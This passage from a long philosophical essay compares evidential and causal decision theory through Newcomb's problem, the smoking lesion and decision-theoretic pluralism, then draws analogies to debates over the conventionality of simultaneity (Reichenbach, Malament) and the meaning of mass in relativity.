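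Her own test divides people into groups that are alike in every other cause of the result, and then compares those who follow the strategy with those who don't. In the smoking example, the other cause is the lesion. Her formula and EDT's differ only in how they weight the two groups:

Cartwright: P(lesion) × 1 + P(no lesion) × 0 = 0.5

EDT: P(lesion | smokes) × 1 + P(no lesion | smokes) × 0 = 0.74

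These are the probabilities of cancer for a smoker. For someone who abstains, Cartwright's formula again gives 0.5, while EDT's gives 0.26. By her test, abstaining is not an effective way to avoid cancer.

The test works only if we divide people by the right factors. Berkeley's graduate school was accused of discrimination because it rejected a larger share of women than of men. Statisticians found that the difference largely disappeared within departments, because women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. This was a reasonable defense, since applying to a crowded department causes people to be rejected. Nobody would have accepted the defense if the difference had disappeared when applicants were divided by roller-skating skill. Cartwright concluded that we need causal laws to tell which divisions matter.

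An evidentialist can reply that Cartwright already knew she was a college teacher. If college teachers with TIAA policies live no longer than other college teachers, then under EDT she has no reason to buy one in order to live longer. This is the tickle defense again, with her job in place of the craving. But it works only for causes the agent knows about. If the teachers who buy policies are also healthier in some way she can't detect in herself, buying one is still good news under EDT.

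### What remains after counterfactuals

Cartwright won in the sense that few philosophers now want to ban causes from medicine or public policy, but she didn't show that causes belong to basic physics. According to PhilPapers' *Causal Eliminativism*, Russell later became more tolerant of causal terms in science, and his modern followers regard causation as real but absent from fundamental physics. Hoefer (2003), in *Humean Effective Strategies*, argues that mechanisms explain why strategies work, with no need for fundamental causal laws.

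In *How To Do Things With Causes* (2009), Cartwright still holds that correlations alone can't identify effective strategies, but she says that her original argument for this "was no good". Knowing that one thing causes another doesn't tell us what will happen when we introduce the cause. California reduced class sizes across the state to improve reading scores, but there were not enough qualified teachers or classrooms, and the scores did not improve. To predict this, officials would have needed to know what else the policy would change.

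This history supports dropping counterfactuals in one sense. Cartwright's 1979 formula uses only the probabilities of ordinary events. She preferred these because researchers can test them by standard methods, whereas there was no method for measuring the probability of a counterfactual. But she still needed to know which factors to hold fixed, and that knowledge served the same purpose as the counterfactuals it replaced.

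EDT goes further, because an agent following it uses all its evidence and holds nothing else fixed. In 1929 Frank Ramsey suggested how this might be enough. He thought that when we are deciding what to do, our act gives us no evidence about the past, though it may give other people some. If agents must treat their own acts this way, conditional probabilities will lead to the same choices as causal reasoning without any causal laws, and an EDT agent will smoke and take both boxes. But anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem does treat the choice as evidence about the past, and it is hard to see what would rule this out except a prior belief that only consequences matter.

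Without Ramsey's restriction, EDT treats a correlation with a lesion like a correlation with a copy's choice, unless the agent has other evidence that makes its act uninformative. Someone who would abstain from smoking when they can't detect the craving can accept this and give up counterfactuals. Most people think abstaining would be pointless, and many of them also think a program should cooperate with its copy. Anyone who holds both views needs a way to distinguish the two correlations, and conditional probabilities alone don't provide one.

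## Pluralism and convention about rational choice

EDT gives odd advice about the smoking lesion, and CDT gives odd advice about bets on the past. We could look for a better theory than either, or we could agree with pluralists that both may be part of the truth about rational choice. Some biologists similarly think there is more than one good way to divide organisms into species. If pluralists are right, there is no single correct counterfactual for choice to discover, and repairing the concept of choice may produce several successor concepts.

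### Vague permissions

In *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, Adam Bales bases his version of pluralism on vagueness. He argues that rational permissibility is indeterminate, and that CDT and EDT each correspond to one sharpening of it, meaning one way of making it precise. "Red" is also vague, so a borderline swatch of paint counts as red on some sharpenings of the word and not on others.

On this view, an act is definitely permissible if both theories permit it and definitely impermissible if neither does. The theories agree about most everyday decisions, so those have definite answers. In Newcomb's problem, only taking one box is permissible if we sharpen the notion of permissibility EDT's way, and only taking both is permissible if we sharpen it CDT's way, so there is no fact of the matter about whether either act is permissible.

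Some options are still impermissible. Suppose you could also take both boxes and burn $500 of the money, and the predictor treats this like taking both boxes. Burning the money is $500 worse than just taking both boxes by either theory, so it is definitely impermissible.

### Choosing when the theories disagree

In *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* (2017), Bales asks which options are worth choosing when it is indeterminate which are permissible. One possible answer is that there is no fact about this either, which would leave you without advice in Newcomb's problem. When no option is permissible on all sharpenings, a more generous rule, which Bales attributes to Williams, lets you choose any option that is permissible on at least one.

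Bales rejects both answers because of a strange example. Alice is about to enter a cabinet. Someone will come out of it later, and it is indeterminate whether that person will be Alice. She has three options:

- Wealth gives $20,000 to the person who comes out.
- Pittance gives that person $1.
- Generous makes that person watch while Alice's brother Bob receives $100,000.

Alice hates Bob, but if she has to watch him receive money, she feels family duty and values that money as much as her own. She doesn't care how much money strangers have. If the person who comes out is Alice, Generous is best and Pittance is worst. If it is someone else, Wealth and Pittance are equally good and Generous is worse. Pittance is therefore permissible on one sharpening, so the generous rule allows it. But choosing Pittance would be absurd, since Wealth is at least as good on both sharpenings and much better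 on one.

The obvious correction is to exclude any option that has a rival like this. Bales then has to decide whether to allow compromises, which are options that are never the best or the worst. His Modest rule forbids them because they are impermissible on every sharpening. Those who think indeterminacy is like uncertainty may want to allow them, since hedging can be sensible when we are uncertain. For these people, Bales proposes Cardinal Hedging, which adds up each option's value across all sharpenings and selects the option with the highest total. He leaves the choice between the two rules to the reader.

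In Newcomb's problem, Modest allows you to take either one box or two, so your choice could vary from one occasion to the next. *Decision making under indeterminacy* describes a model of the mind that supports such inconstancy, with rules called Caprice and Randomize. But if you picked at random and the predictor couldn't foresee the result, the predictor would no longer be right 99% of the time, and you would be facing a different problem.

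Cardinal Hedging gives a definite answer if we measure value in dollars on both sharpenings. As before, *p* is the probability that box B is full.

| | Value by EDT | Value by CDT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $11,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $12,000 |

The rule recommends one box by a margin of $978,000. It also agrees with EDT about the smoking lesion, where, with the earlier figures, abstaining totals $1,240,000 and smoking $762,000. In both problems, the options differ by only $1,000 under CDT but by hundreds of thousands under EDT, so EDT's preference decides the total. The rule therefore won't satisfy anyone who became a pluralist because EDT seemed wrong about smoking.

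Bales's rule gives the sharpenings equal weight, though he mentions that one might question this. If CDT had between 479 and 979 times the weight of EDT, the rule would recommend smoking and taking one box, as FDT does. But this result depends entirely on the amounts of money in the examples, and the weighting would not give an agent any reason to treat a lesion differently from a predictor.

### Different standards for different problems

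Bales thinks there may be no fact about what is permissible. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, thinks there is always a fact, but that different quantities determine it on different occasions. He rejects EDT because he is convinced that you must take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and he rejects CDT because of cases like the Frustrater.

In this game, you may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate you has already divided $100 between the boxes.

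| Prediction | Box A | Box B | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| You take A | $0 | $100 | $40 |
| You take B | $100 | $0 | $40 |
| You take the envelope | $50 | $50 | $40 |

Whatever you believe about the prediction, your expected payoffs for the two boxes add up to $100. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more by CDT, so a CDT agent never takes the envelope. But the box it takes will almost certainly be empty. Spencer thinks you should take the envelope, as EDT recommends.

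It may seem that we only need to find a better quantity to maximize. Spencer uses another game to argue that no quantity of the usual kind will do. One of two boxes, white or black, contains $100, and the other is empty. You receive the contents of the box you point to, plus $5 if you point with your right hand. The predictor again tries to put the money in the other box, but she scans only the half of your brain that controls your right side. She is right 90% of the time about pointing with the right hand and 50% of the time about pointing with the left. The expected payoffs, given each act, are

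Right hand: 0.1 × $105 + 0.9 × $5 = $15

Left hand: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50

Spencer thinks you should use your left hand, even though your right hand would get you $5 more from the same box whatever it contains. Now suppose you can point only to the white box, and your only choice is which hand to use. Spencer regards this as another version of Newcomb's problem, so he thinks you should use your right hand and collect the extra $5.

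Removing the black box has reversed the order of the two remaining options. The expected values that CDT and EDT use can't produce such a reversal, because an option's value doesn't depend on which other options there are. If Spencer is right about both games, no theory that always maximizes a value of this kind can be correct.

One could invent a quantity that does depend on the other options. Spencer describes a trivial one, which assigns 1 to every permissible act and 0 to every other act. Maximizing it would always give the right answer but would not explain why any act is permissible. The argument also depends on accepting both of his verdicts, so a strict evidentialist, who would use the left hand in both games, has no reason to become a pluralist, and neither does a strict causal decision theorist, who would use the right hand in both.

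### How much of the past to hold fixed

Spencer's theory begins with the idea that a reason for an act should still be a reason once you have decided to act on it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that decides to take both boxes can still see that this gets it $1,000 more. But in the Frustrater, an agent that decides to take box A concludes that the money is in box B. So Spencer says that CDT's expected value can't guide anyone in that game, and that agents need some other quantity to guide them.

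He finds one by holding less of the past fixed. Let *h* be a possible history of the world up to some time before the decision, together with the laws of nature. Let V(*a*, *h*) be the value EDT would give to act *a* if the agent knew that *h* was true. The value of the act is then

U(*a*) = Σ P(*h*) × V(*a*, *h*)

where the sum runs over the possible histories. If the histories run right up to the decision, this gives the same values as CDT. If we shorten them to nothing and leave out the laws too, it gives the same values as EDT. Spencer starts at CDT's end and shortens the histories only until some option looks best both before and after the agent decides on it.

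In the Frustrater, he has to shorten the histories so that they end before the prediction, and they then don't determine which box contains the money. Because the predictor is reliable, each box is then worth almost nothing, while the envelope is worth $40. In Newcomb's problem, he does not have to shorten the histories.

This is the kind of rule Leong wanted and could not find, a principled way to change only part of the past. But it doesn't support Leong's conclusion that we should take one box. Under this rule, a program should also defect against an exact copy of itself, because defecting still looks better once the program has decided to defect.

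Spencer considers a simpler theory that uses CDT where CDT can guide the agent and EDT everywhere else. He rejects it because of a more complicated version of the game with the two hands, in which either of two assistants might hide the money. Whichever hand you use, one assistant predicts your choice correctly 90% of the time and the other 50%. Two days ago, another predictor guessed which hand you would use, and she chose the more accurate assistant if she expected you to use your right.

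EDT again assigns a value of about $50 to using your left hand and about $15 to using your right. But using your left hand now only gives you evidence that you are playing against the weaker assistant, and no longer exploits a weakness in the prediction. Whichever assistant you are playing against, using your right hand is worth $5 more, so Spencer recommends it.

He admits that people's intuitions about such complicated cases are sometimes unclear. His theory's recommendation also reverses if the assistants predict before the other predictor does, and he isn't sure whether this reversal is a mistake. It is hard to see why the order should matter to someone who just wants the money.

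In another of his examples, the advice depends on what you expect to do. A reliable predictor has placed the money under three shells as follows.

| Prediction | Shell A | Shell B | Shell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You choose A | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| You choose B | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| You choose C | $0 | $10 | $9 |

If you are confident that you will choose A, Spencer thinks you must choose it, since the other shells are probably empty. If you are not, he thinks you should choose B or C, although you will then wish you had chosen the other of the two. Spencer accepts that two people with the same options and desires may get different advice because they began with different expectations about themselves, and that the one who expected to choose A will probably get only $5. A programmer might prefer a program that does not start out expecting to choose A.

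To support his preference for CDT, Spencer scores each quantity by how much an agent can expect to gain from maximizing it. In his simulation of 15,000 random four-option decision problems, with scores scaled so that CDT's average was 1, three intermediate quantities scored 0.978, 0.969 and 0.965, and EDT scored 0.964. But his method values each act by CDT's own formula, so no other quantity could have scored higher than CDT. Spencer replies that he has found no plausible way to score EDT above CDT without sometimes also scoring EDT above a rule that always picks the best outcome. This challenges evidentialists, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the dispute is about that formula.

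### The wording of a problem

Leong once suggested that some of these disputes arise because we haven't decided what the problems mean. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, he considers the version of Newcomb's problem in which you can see the million in box B. To imagine you taking both boxes, we have to suppose that box B isn't full, that a different rule determines whether it is filled, or that the predictor can be wrong.

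Leong thinks people usually relax the assumption that you are really looking at a full box, and allow that the predictor may only be simulating you looking at one. He says that a social convention makes this natural, and that mathematics doesn't require it. A reader answered with a short computer program in which taking both boxes is consistent. Leong replied that the program might be correct, but that someone still had to justify using it to represent a problem stated in words.

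In November 2019, he developed the idea in *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* by comparing pairs of sentences. The predictor in these sentences is called Omega, as is common on LessWrong.

- "Omega is a perfect predictor" suggests that Omega would be right whatever you chose. If you instead learn from an infallible source that Omega will predict your choice correctly, this may be true only of the choice you actually make.
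- "The first box always contains $1000" seems to cover the imagined worlds as well as the actual one. Without "always", it is unclear whether the sentence does.

The wording can change which act looks better. Suppose you see the million in box B and will in fact take only that box, and we ask what you would have got by taking both. If Omega is also right in the imagined world, B is empty there and you get $1,000. If Omega only has to be right in the actual world, B can still be full, in which case you get $1,001,000. Taking only B gets you $1,000,000, so it is better on the first reading and worse on the second.

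This is a sensible way to interpret a puzzle. Some people who disagree about Newcomb's problem may have different predictors in mind, and they could find out by asking each other. But an agent facing real boxes can't make one act better by describing the boxes differently. A convention is harmless when nothing we care about depends on it. Some philosophers regard the definition of simultaneity for distant events this way, but in Newcomb's problem a million dollars may depend on the convention we choose.

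From the start, it seemed odd to Leong that convention should determine what counts as a good decision. One reader told him that there is only one world and that the paired sentences differ only in how confused they sound. Leong mostly agreed but thought we could still construct a "meaningful (but non-unique)" notion of counterfactuals.

By August 2022, he doubted that convention was enough. He thought it might describe how people construct counterfactuals, but not how they should. He became more interested in how evolution gave us our conflicting intuitions, which he thought might help us reconcile them. Evolution can explain why our intuitions aren't arbitrary. But if our ancestors never met anything like Omega, their success is doubtful evidence of which intuition to trust when we do.

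### Counterfactuals and chairs

A commenter on one of Leong's later essays compared counterfactuals to the word "chair". If you ask someone to bring a chair from the next room, they will usually bring what you want, even if neither of you could say exactly what counts as a chair. Similarly, we can ask what would have happened if Lee Harvey Oswald had not shot President Kennedy without deciding whether to imagine a brief failure of the laws of physics inside his gun. If someone answers that the American economy would now be slightly larger, you may learn that they think Kennedy had good economic policies.

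Some ways of using "chair" are better for communication than others, but we can't pick out one best boundary by its usefulness. The reader thinks the same is true of counterfactuals. We also can't work out what to do from the meaning of a word, since someone can use "chair" correctly and never sit on one. The reader, who favors EDT, is happy to use counterfactuals about Oswald in the usual way but doesn't think counterfactuals of this kind should guide our decisions.

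Leong agreed with almost all of this, but thought that the various kinds of counterfactual were probably built on the same intuitions. If so, we may learn something about how we choose from the way we talk about Oswald. An evidentialist can also accept the comparison more easily than a causal decision theorist can. EDT ranks options without counterfactuals, so its supporters can leave the boundaries of counterfactuals vague. A CDT agent uses counterfactuals to decide, so moving those boundaries can change what it does.

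### Two theorists who stop disagreeing

If "rational" has several acceptable meanings, perhaps we can end the dispute by saying which one we mean. Luke Muehlhauser recommended this method for disputes about morality in an essay on LessWrong. He illustrated it with the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. The tree makes the air vibrate but doesn't give anyone an experience of hearing, and once we have said this without using the word "sound", we have nothing left to argue about.

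Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, responded with an imaginary conversation between two people who like this method. They disagree about whether it is rational to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem, so they agree to replace "rational" with something more precise. The two-boxer says he meant that CDT recommends taking both boxes, and the one-boxer says he meant that EDT recommends taking one. Both statements are true, so they conclude that they don't disagree. Dai asked what they had done wrong.

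Muehlhauser answered that the theorists had cleared up one confusion and could now discuss their real disagreement, about which act had the highest expected value. But Dai pointed out that an act has an expected value only relative to a decision theory, so the theorists would be back to their original dispute. Muehlhauser then suggested that they disagreed about which act was most likely to fulfil the agent's desires. This doesn't help much either, because the evidentialist would take "most likely" to mean most likely given that the agent performs the act, while the causal decision theorist would take it to mean most likely to result from the act.

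Dai later made the same point with a simpler example. Suppose you ask Bob, a causal decision theorist, what you should do in Newcomb's problem, and he tells you to take both boxes. He can't mean only that CDT's formula gives this answer, because a one-boxer can agree with that and still think Bob's advice is bad. He also seems to mean that CDT is the correct theory, and Dai asked how anyone could translate that claim into mathematics or physics.

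Muehlhauser admitted that such translations are hard. He revised his essay to warn that a definition we adopt may not match what we meant all along. He still thought such definitions were useful, since we have to act before anyone has solved these problems. He also continued to think that if talk about what we ought to do can't be translated into facts of mathematics and physics, it probably doesn't refer to anything.

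The two theorists do seem to have lost a real question. They agree about what each formula recommends, and they could also agree about how often the predictor is right and that people who take one box usually leave with more money. But each still has to take one box or two, whereas in the case of the tree, nobody had to do anything once the facts were clear.

It doesn't follow that their remaining question has a correct answer. Two friends may agree about everything on the menus of two restaurants and still have to decide where to eat. If the choice between CDT and EDT is like that, the theorists have to make a decision, and there is nothing left to discover. Bales's view allows for this, but most people in the dispute don't treat the choice as a matter of taste. Spencer thinks someone who takes one box has made a mistake, and defenders of FDT think the same of someone who takes both.

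## What relativity did to simultaneity and mass

The choice between CDT and EDT may have a correct answer, or people may just have to decide. The change in physicists' concept of simultaneity may have involved both a discovery and a decision. Early in the 20th century, facts about light showed that the ordinary idea of simultaneity does not work for distant events, so physicists had to replace it. Philosophers still disagree about whether the facts also determined its replacement.

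### Einstein's definition

People used to assume that an event on the Sun and an event on Earth happen at the same moment either for every observer or for none. In *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, Einstein (1905) first considered the easier case of events that happen close together. When we say that a train arrives at 7 o'clock, we mean that it arrives at the same time as the small hand of a nearby watch points to 7. For a distant event, we need a second clock there and some way to tell whether the two clocks agree.

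He considered using a single clock and recording when the light from each distant event reaches it. The results would then depend on where the clock is, so he used a signal that travels both ways. A flash leaves clock A at time t₁, reaches clock B at time t_B, and arrives back at A at time t₂. The clocks are synchronized if

t_B − t₁ = t₂ − t_B

If the flash leaves A at zero and returns after 2 microseconds (millionths of a second), B should read 1 microsecond when the flash arrives. Two distant events are simultaneous if synchronized clocks beside them show the same time.

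Einstein made it true by definition that light takes equally long in each direction, and did not claim to have measured it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conventionality of Simultaneity* mentions a similar method for judging simultaneity in St. Augustine's *Confessions*, written in 397. Two women give birth in different houses, and a messenger leaves each house at the moment of birth. The messengers meet halfway, so if they travelled equally fast, the births were simultaneous.

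Einstein combined this definition with two principles. The laws of physics are the same for all observers who move steadily relative to one another, and the speed of light in empty space does not depend on how its source moves. It follows that observers moving relative to one another disagree about which events are simultaneous.

### A difference of 0.75 microseconds

Suppose two lamps stand 300 meters apart beside a railway track, one to the west and one to the east. A flash of light from the midpoint switches both on. Light travels about 300 meters in a microsecond, so for someone standing by the track, the flash takes about half a microsecond to reach each lamp, and both light up at the same time.

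A passenger is travelling east at 0.6 times the speed of light. In her frame of reference, which is the system of rulers and clocks that travel with her, the track and the lamps are moving west. Relativity implies that moving objects are shorter by a factor of 1.25 at this speed, so each lamp is 120 meters from the midpoint instead of 150. The east lamp is moving towards the flash and the west lamp away from it. Writing *c* for the speed of light, she calculates

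East lamp: 120 m / (*c* + 0.6*c*) = 0.25 microseconds

West lamp: 120 m / (*c* − 0.6*c*) = 1 microsecond

In her frame, the east lamp lights up 0.75 microseconds before the west lamp. For a passenger travelling west at the same speed, the west lamp lights up first by the same amount. Nobody has made a mistake, and the laws of physics give no reason to prefer one frame to another.

Observers can disagree about the order of two events only if neither event could have affected the other, so they all agree on the order of causes and effects. In the eastbound passenger's frame, the lamps light up 375 meters and 0.75 microseconds apart. Light travels only 225 meters in that time, so neither lamp's lighting could have affected the other's.

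In a car travelling at 30 meters per second, the difference would be a tenth of a trillionth of a second. People had no reason to notice that their concept failed, because they had used it only where it worked. CDT and FDT similarly agree when nothing in the world predicts or copies the agent. Their disagreement grows as the prediction or copy matches the agent more closely, just as the effects of relativity grow with speed. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent always values defecting at $1,000 more than cooperating. An FDT agent does the same when the two players have a 50% chance of making the same choice. If similar reasoning raises that chance to 50.01%, the FDT agent values defecting at only $800 more, and at 60% it prefers to cooperate.

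This explains how the ordinary concept of choice could serve people well and still fail in Newcomb's problem. It doesn't show what should replace that concept, since EDT and UDT also agree with CDT in the easy cases.

### Reichenbach's parameter

Observers who are at rest relative to one another could also disagree about simultaneity if they adopted different definitions. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out that Einstein's rule is one of many. Suppose again that a flash leaves A at time t₁, is reflected at B, and returns at time t₂. Reichenbach allowed the arrival at B to be simultaneous with the event at A that happens at time

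t₁ + ε(t₂ − t₁)

where ε is any number between 0 and 1. Einstein's choice is ½. If A and B are 300 meters apart and we choose ¼ instead, the flash takes half a microsecond to get there and one and a half to get back. It therefore travels out at 600,000 kilometers per second and returns at 200,000. The round trip still takes 2 microseconds.

We can't find the right value by timing light in one direction, because that requires synchronized clocks at both ends, and how to synchronize them is what we are trying to find out. *Einstein's Hidden Scaffolding, with a Glance at Poincaré* (2025) notes that Hippolyte Fizeau's 1849 measurement of the speed of light gave only the round-trip speed. So did the later experiments that looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance in which light waves were supposed to travel.

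Less direct methods have the same problem. Suppose an explosion midway between A and B throws out two equal particles. We can't use conservation of momentum to establish that they arrive simultaneously without already having synchronized clocks, because momentum depends on velocity in one direction. More generally, we can redescribe any proposed experiment with the clocks set to another value of ε. The laws will look unfamiliar, but no observation will contradict them. John Winnie rewrote all of special relativity this way in 1970.

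Reichenbach and the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum concluded that the value of ε is a convention. They thought that two events are non-simultaneous as a matter of fact only if one could causally influence the other. If signals could be arbitrarily fast, as Newton's physics allowed, only one event at A could be simultaneous with a given event at B. Because no signal can outrun light, there is instead an interval of candidate events at A, which lasts 2 microseconds in the example. On this view, physicists had to repair the concept of simultaneity because signal speed is limited, but they had a choice about how to do it.

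Einstein's value of ½ gives the simplest equations. Grünbaum replied that this makes the theory easier to write down without reducing what it assumes. *Chukchi Myths perspective on Special Relativity* (2025) also holds that only mathematical simplicity favors ½, and credits Frank Tangherlini with recognizing in 1958 that relativity is compatible with a simultaneity that is the same in every frame. We can therefore keep simultaneity the same for everyone if we let the speed of light depend on its direction. CDT makes a somewhat similar trade-off when it keeps the past fixed and lets the agent imagine a broken law.

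### Malament's theorem

Malament (1977), in *Causal Theories of Time and the Conventionality of Simultaneity*, argued that causal facts do single out one relation of simultaneity. Grünbaum had argued from the premises that they do not, and that relations in time are factual only if causal facts single them out. Critics had mostly rejected the second premise, since there might be facts about time that do not reduce to facts about causes.

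He began with two ingredients. One is the relation of causal connectibility, which holds between two events if light or a material particle could travel from one to the other, in either direction. The other is the history of a single observer who never accelerates. He then placed three requirements on a relation of simultaneity for this observer:

- Causal connectibility and the observer's history are enough to define it. If we rearrange all events in a way that preserves these two ingredients, the relation must therefore stay the same too.
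- It is an equivalence relation. Every event is simultaneous with itself, if one event is simultaneous with another then the reverse is also true, and two events simultaneous with a third are simultaneous with each other.
- It makes some event in the observer's history simultaneous with some event outside it, but does not make all events simultaneous.

Malament proved that Einstein's relation, with ε equal to ½, is the only one that meets these requirements.

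The proof uses symmetries. We can rotate everything around the observer, enlarge or shrink everything, move everything forward or backward in time, or swap past and future, without changing which events are causally connectible or which belong to the observer's history. Suppose that a relation makes an event *p* in the observer's history simultaneous with a distant event *q* that is later than *p* by Einstein's standard. If we swap past and future around *p*, we get an equally distant event that is earlier than *p*, and it must be simultaneous with *p* too. By rotating and resizing, we get a double cone of such events, with its tip at *p* and its halves opening towards the future and the past. Every other event in the observer's history has a cone like this, and the cones intersect. Events simultaneous with a common event are simultaneous with each other, so all events would be simultaneous,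 which the third requirement rules out.

If *q* is simultaneous with *p* by Einstein's standard, swapping past and future leaves *q* where it is. The rotations and enlargements then produce the flat slice of events that Einstein's definition gives.

Malament also showed that if we leave out the observer, any equivalence relation defined from causal connectibility that makes even two distinct events simultaneous makes all events simultaneous. Causal connectibility alone therefore gives no useful simultaneity relation that is the same for everyone. The philosophers Roberto Torretti and John Norton took the uniqueness theorem to refute the view that Einstein's choice of ½ was only a convention.

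### Past and future

Sarkar and Stachel (1999), in *Did Malament Prove the Non-Conventionality of Simultaneity*, objected that there is no physical reason to require simultaneity to stay the same when past and future are swapped. Without this condition, another relation meets Malament's remaining requirements, one that counts events as simultaneous if their light reaches the observer at the same moment. Under this definition, a star we see exploding now is exploding now, even if we would normally say it exploded a thousand years ago. Einstein had considered this definition and put it aside.

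Each relation has its own advantage. Einstein's gives the same results for all observers at rest in a frame, wherever they are. The one based on what an observer sees does not depend on how fast the observer is moving. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Discussion of Malament's Theorem* points out that the second relation makes some causally connectible events simultaneous, so Reichenbach and Grünbaum could hardly welcome it.

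Rynasiewicz (2000), in *Definition, Convention, and Simultaneity*, answered that Sarkar and Stachel had misunderstood what it takes to define a relation. Causal connectibility does not distinguish past from future, so nothing defined from it can do so either. Besnard (2011), in *Simultaneity in Minkowski spacetime*, calls Sarkar and Stachel's paper the biggest source of confusion in the debate, because they had to choose arbitrarily which half of a cone to call the future. *Time of Philosophers, Time of Physicists, Time of Mathematicians* (2011) describes a generalized theorem that allows definitions to use the direction of time. Further relations then become definable, including the one based on what the observer sees. This part of the dispute is therefore about what we may use in a definition.

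Giulini (2000), in *Uniqueness of Simultaneity*, agrees that physics gives no reason to require simultaneity to stay the same when past and future are swapped. He adds that it need not stay the same under enlargement either, because the real laws would change if everything doubled in size. Without these two conditions, many strange relations qualify as simultaneity. One of them divides the events at each moment into concentric shells around the observer and counts only events in the same shell as simultaneous.

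Giulini restored the uniqueness of Einstein's simultaneity relation by starting with a whole family of observers at rest relative to one another and requiring that no physical object could be present at two simultaneous events. But Giulini notes that every proof of uniqueness relies on conditions that someone could call conventional.

A different objection, from Allen Janis and Grünbaum, is that Malament's theorem gives each moving observer a different simultaneity relation, and nothing prevents one observer from using another's. A person beside the track who adopted the eastbound passenger's standard would be using an ε of 0.2 for signals sent east. On their view, the freedom to choose an observer is the same freedom that Reichenbach had described.

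Some papers take intermediate positions. Ben-Yami's *Causality and temporal order in special relativity* (2006) argues that Malament's uniqueness result fails once we drop the assumption that the observer never accelerates, but that this failure does not make simultaneity conventional again. Mamone Capria's *Simultaneity as an Invariant Equivalence Relation* (2012) concludes that theorems of this kind do not help settle whether simultaneity is conventional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the debate as far from settled.

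### A uniqueness theorem for counterfactuals

Someone who holds the discovery view would want a theorem like Malament's for counterfactuals. We would list what the counterfactuals may depend on, such as the agent's probabilities and its source code. We would then add a few modest requirements, such as that an agent should take $10 instead of $5, and that rewriting its code in another programming language should not change its choices. If exactly one construction satisfied all of these, it would be much harder to claim that the theories are merely different conventions.

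The dispute about Malament suggests where people would object. Suppose the theorem lets us use only the agent's probabilities. We can then define EDT's conditional probabilities, at least for acts with a probability above zero. The causal surgery that CDT uses can't be defined, because the same probabilities can fit two diagrams whose arrows point in opposite directions. For example, if two switches are always in the same position, either one might control the other. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but surgery on the first switch moves the second only if the first controls it.

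CDT's counterfactuals also become definable if we add a causal diagram to the ingredients, and FDT's do if we add a diagram of logical dependencies. Something similar happens to simultaneity when we add the direction of time. A causal decision theorist would reject a theorem that left out causes, and a defender of FDT would reject one that left out logical dependencies.

Such a theorem would still be useful, since anyone who rejected the result would have to say which requirement was wrong. Impossibility results may help more. Malament's proof that causal connectibility alone gives no useful simultaneity resembles Elga's proof about bets on the past and the laws. From each we learn that we can't keep everything we wanted, but not what to give up.

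### Newton's "mass"

Relativity also changed the concept of mass, though in a different way. Newton had one word, and relativity offers two quantities that it might stand for. Proper mass, *m*, is the same in every frame of reference. Relativistic mass grows with speed and is equal to γ*m*, where

γ = 1 / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

At 0.6 times the speed of light, γ is 1.25, so a body with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. At the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometers per second, the two masses differ by only about five parts in a billion, so Newton had no reason to distinguish them.

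The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that Newton and Einstein used the word "mass" for different things, even at low speeds. Hartry Field took a less drastic view in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). He said that Newton's word "partially denoted proper mass and partially denoted relativistic mass", and therefore did not fully denote either (quoted in Rivadulla, 2004, *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*).

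The difficulty is that neither quantity obeys all of Newton's principles.

| Newtonian principle | Proper mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass is the same for every observer | yes | no |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | no | yes |
| A collision leaves the total mass unchanged | no | yes |
| Force is mass times acceleration | no | only for forces at right angles to the motion |

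Suppose two lumps of clay, each with a proper mass of 1 kilogram and each moving at 0.6 times the speed of light, collide head-on and stick together. Until the heat escapes, the combined lump has a proper mass of 2.5 kilograms, though the separate proper masses added up to only 2. The total relativistic mass is 2.5 kilograms both before and after the collision.

On Field's account, a sentence of Newton's about mass is true if it is true on both readings of "mass", and false if it is false on both. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is therefore true. "A body's mass is the same for every observer" is neither true nor false, because it is true of proper mass but false of relativistic mass.

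Field gives an older example in a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight, so it is unclear which of them people meant by "heavier". They almost always compared objects at the surface of the Earth, where the one with more mass also weighs more. A 10-kilogram rock on the Moon has more mass than a 3-kilogram rock on the Earth but weighs less, and earlier usage doesn't determine which is heavier.

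### Earman and Fine's reply

John Earman and Arthur Fine answered Field in 1977. They thought there was strong evidence that Newton's "mass" had always referred to proper mass. Rivadulla agrees, and regards relativistic mass as a redundant quantity. His main argument is that relativity contains a mass that belongs to the body itself, as Newton's did. Observers disagree about a body's energy *E* and momentum *p*, but they all calculate the same *m* from

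*m*²*c*² = (*E*/*c*)² − *p*²

The 1-kilogram body moving at 0.6 times the speed of light has an *E*/*c* of 1.25 and a *p* of 0.75, in units of one kilogram times the speed of light. Since 1.25² − 0.75² = 1, its mass is still 1 kilogram. Rivadulla attributes the increase in momentum to γ and sees no need for a mass that increases with speed.

Petkov notes in *On Relativistic Mass* that in 1905 Einstein defined two masses that vary with speed, but that he later avoided the idea and, in a 1948 letter, recommended using only the mass of a body at rest. According to a physicist Rivadulla cites, most leading physics journals had dropped relativistic mass by 1990.

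This is good evidence that proper mass is the more useful concept today, but weaker evidence about what Newton's word referred to in the 17th century. The reply relies mostly on Newton's belief that a body's mass does not depend on the observer. Someone who gave more weight to his beliefs about momentum and collisions could reach the opposite conclusion.

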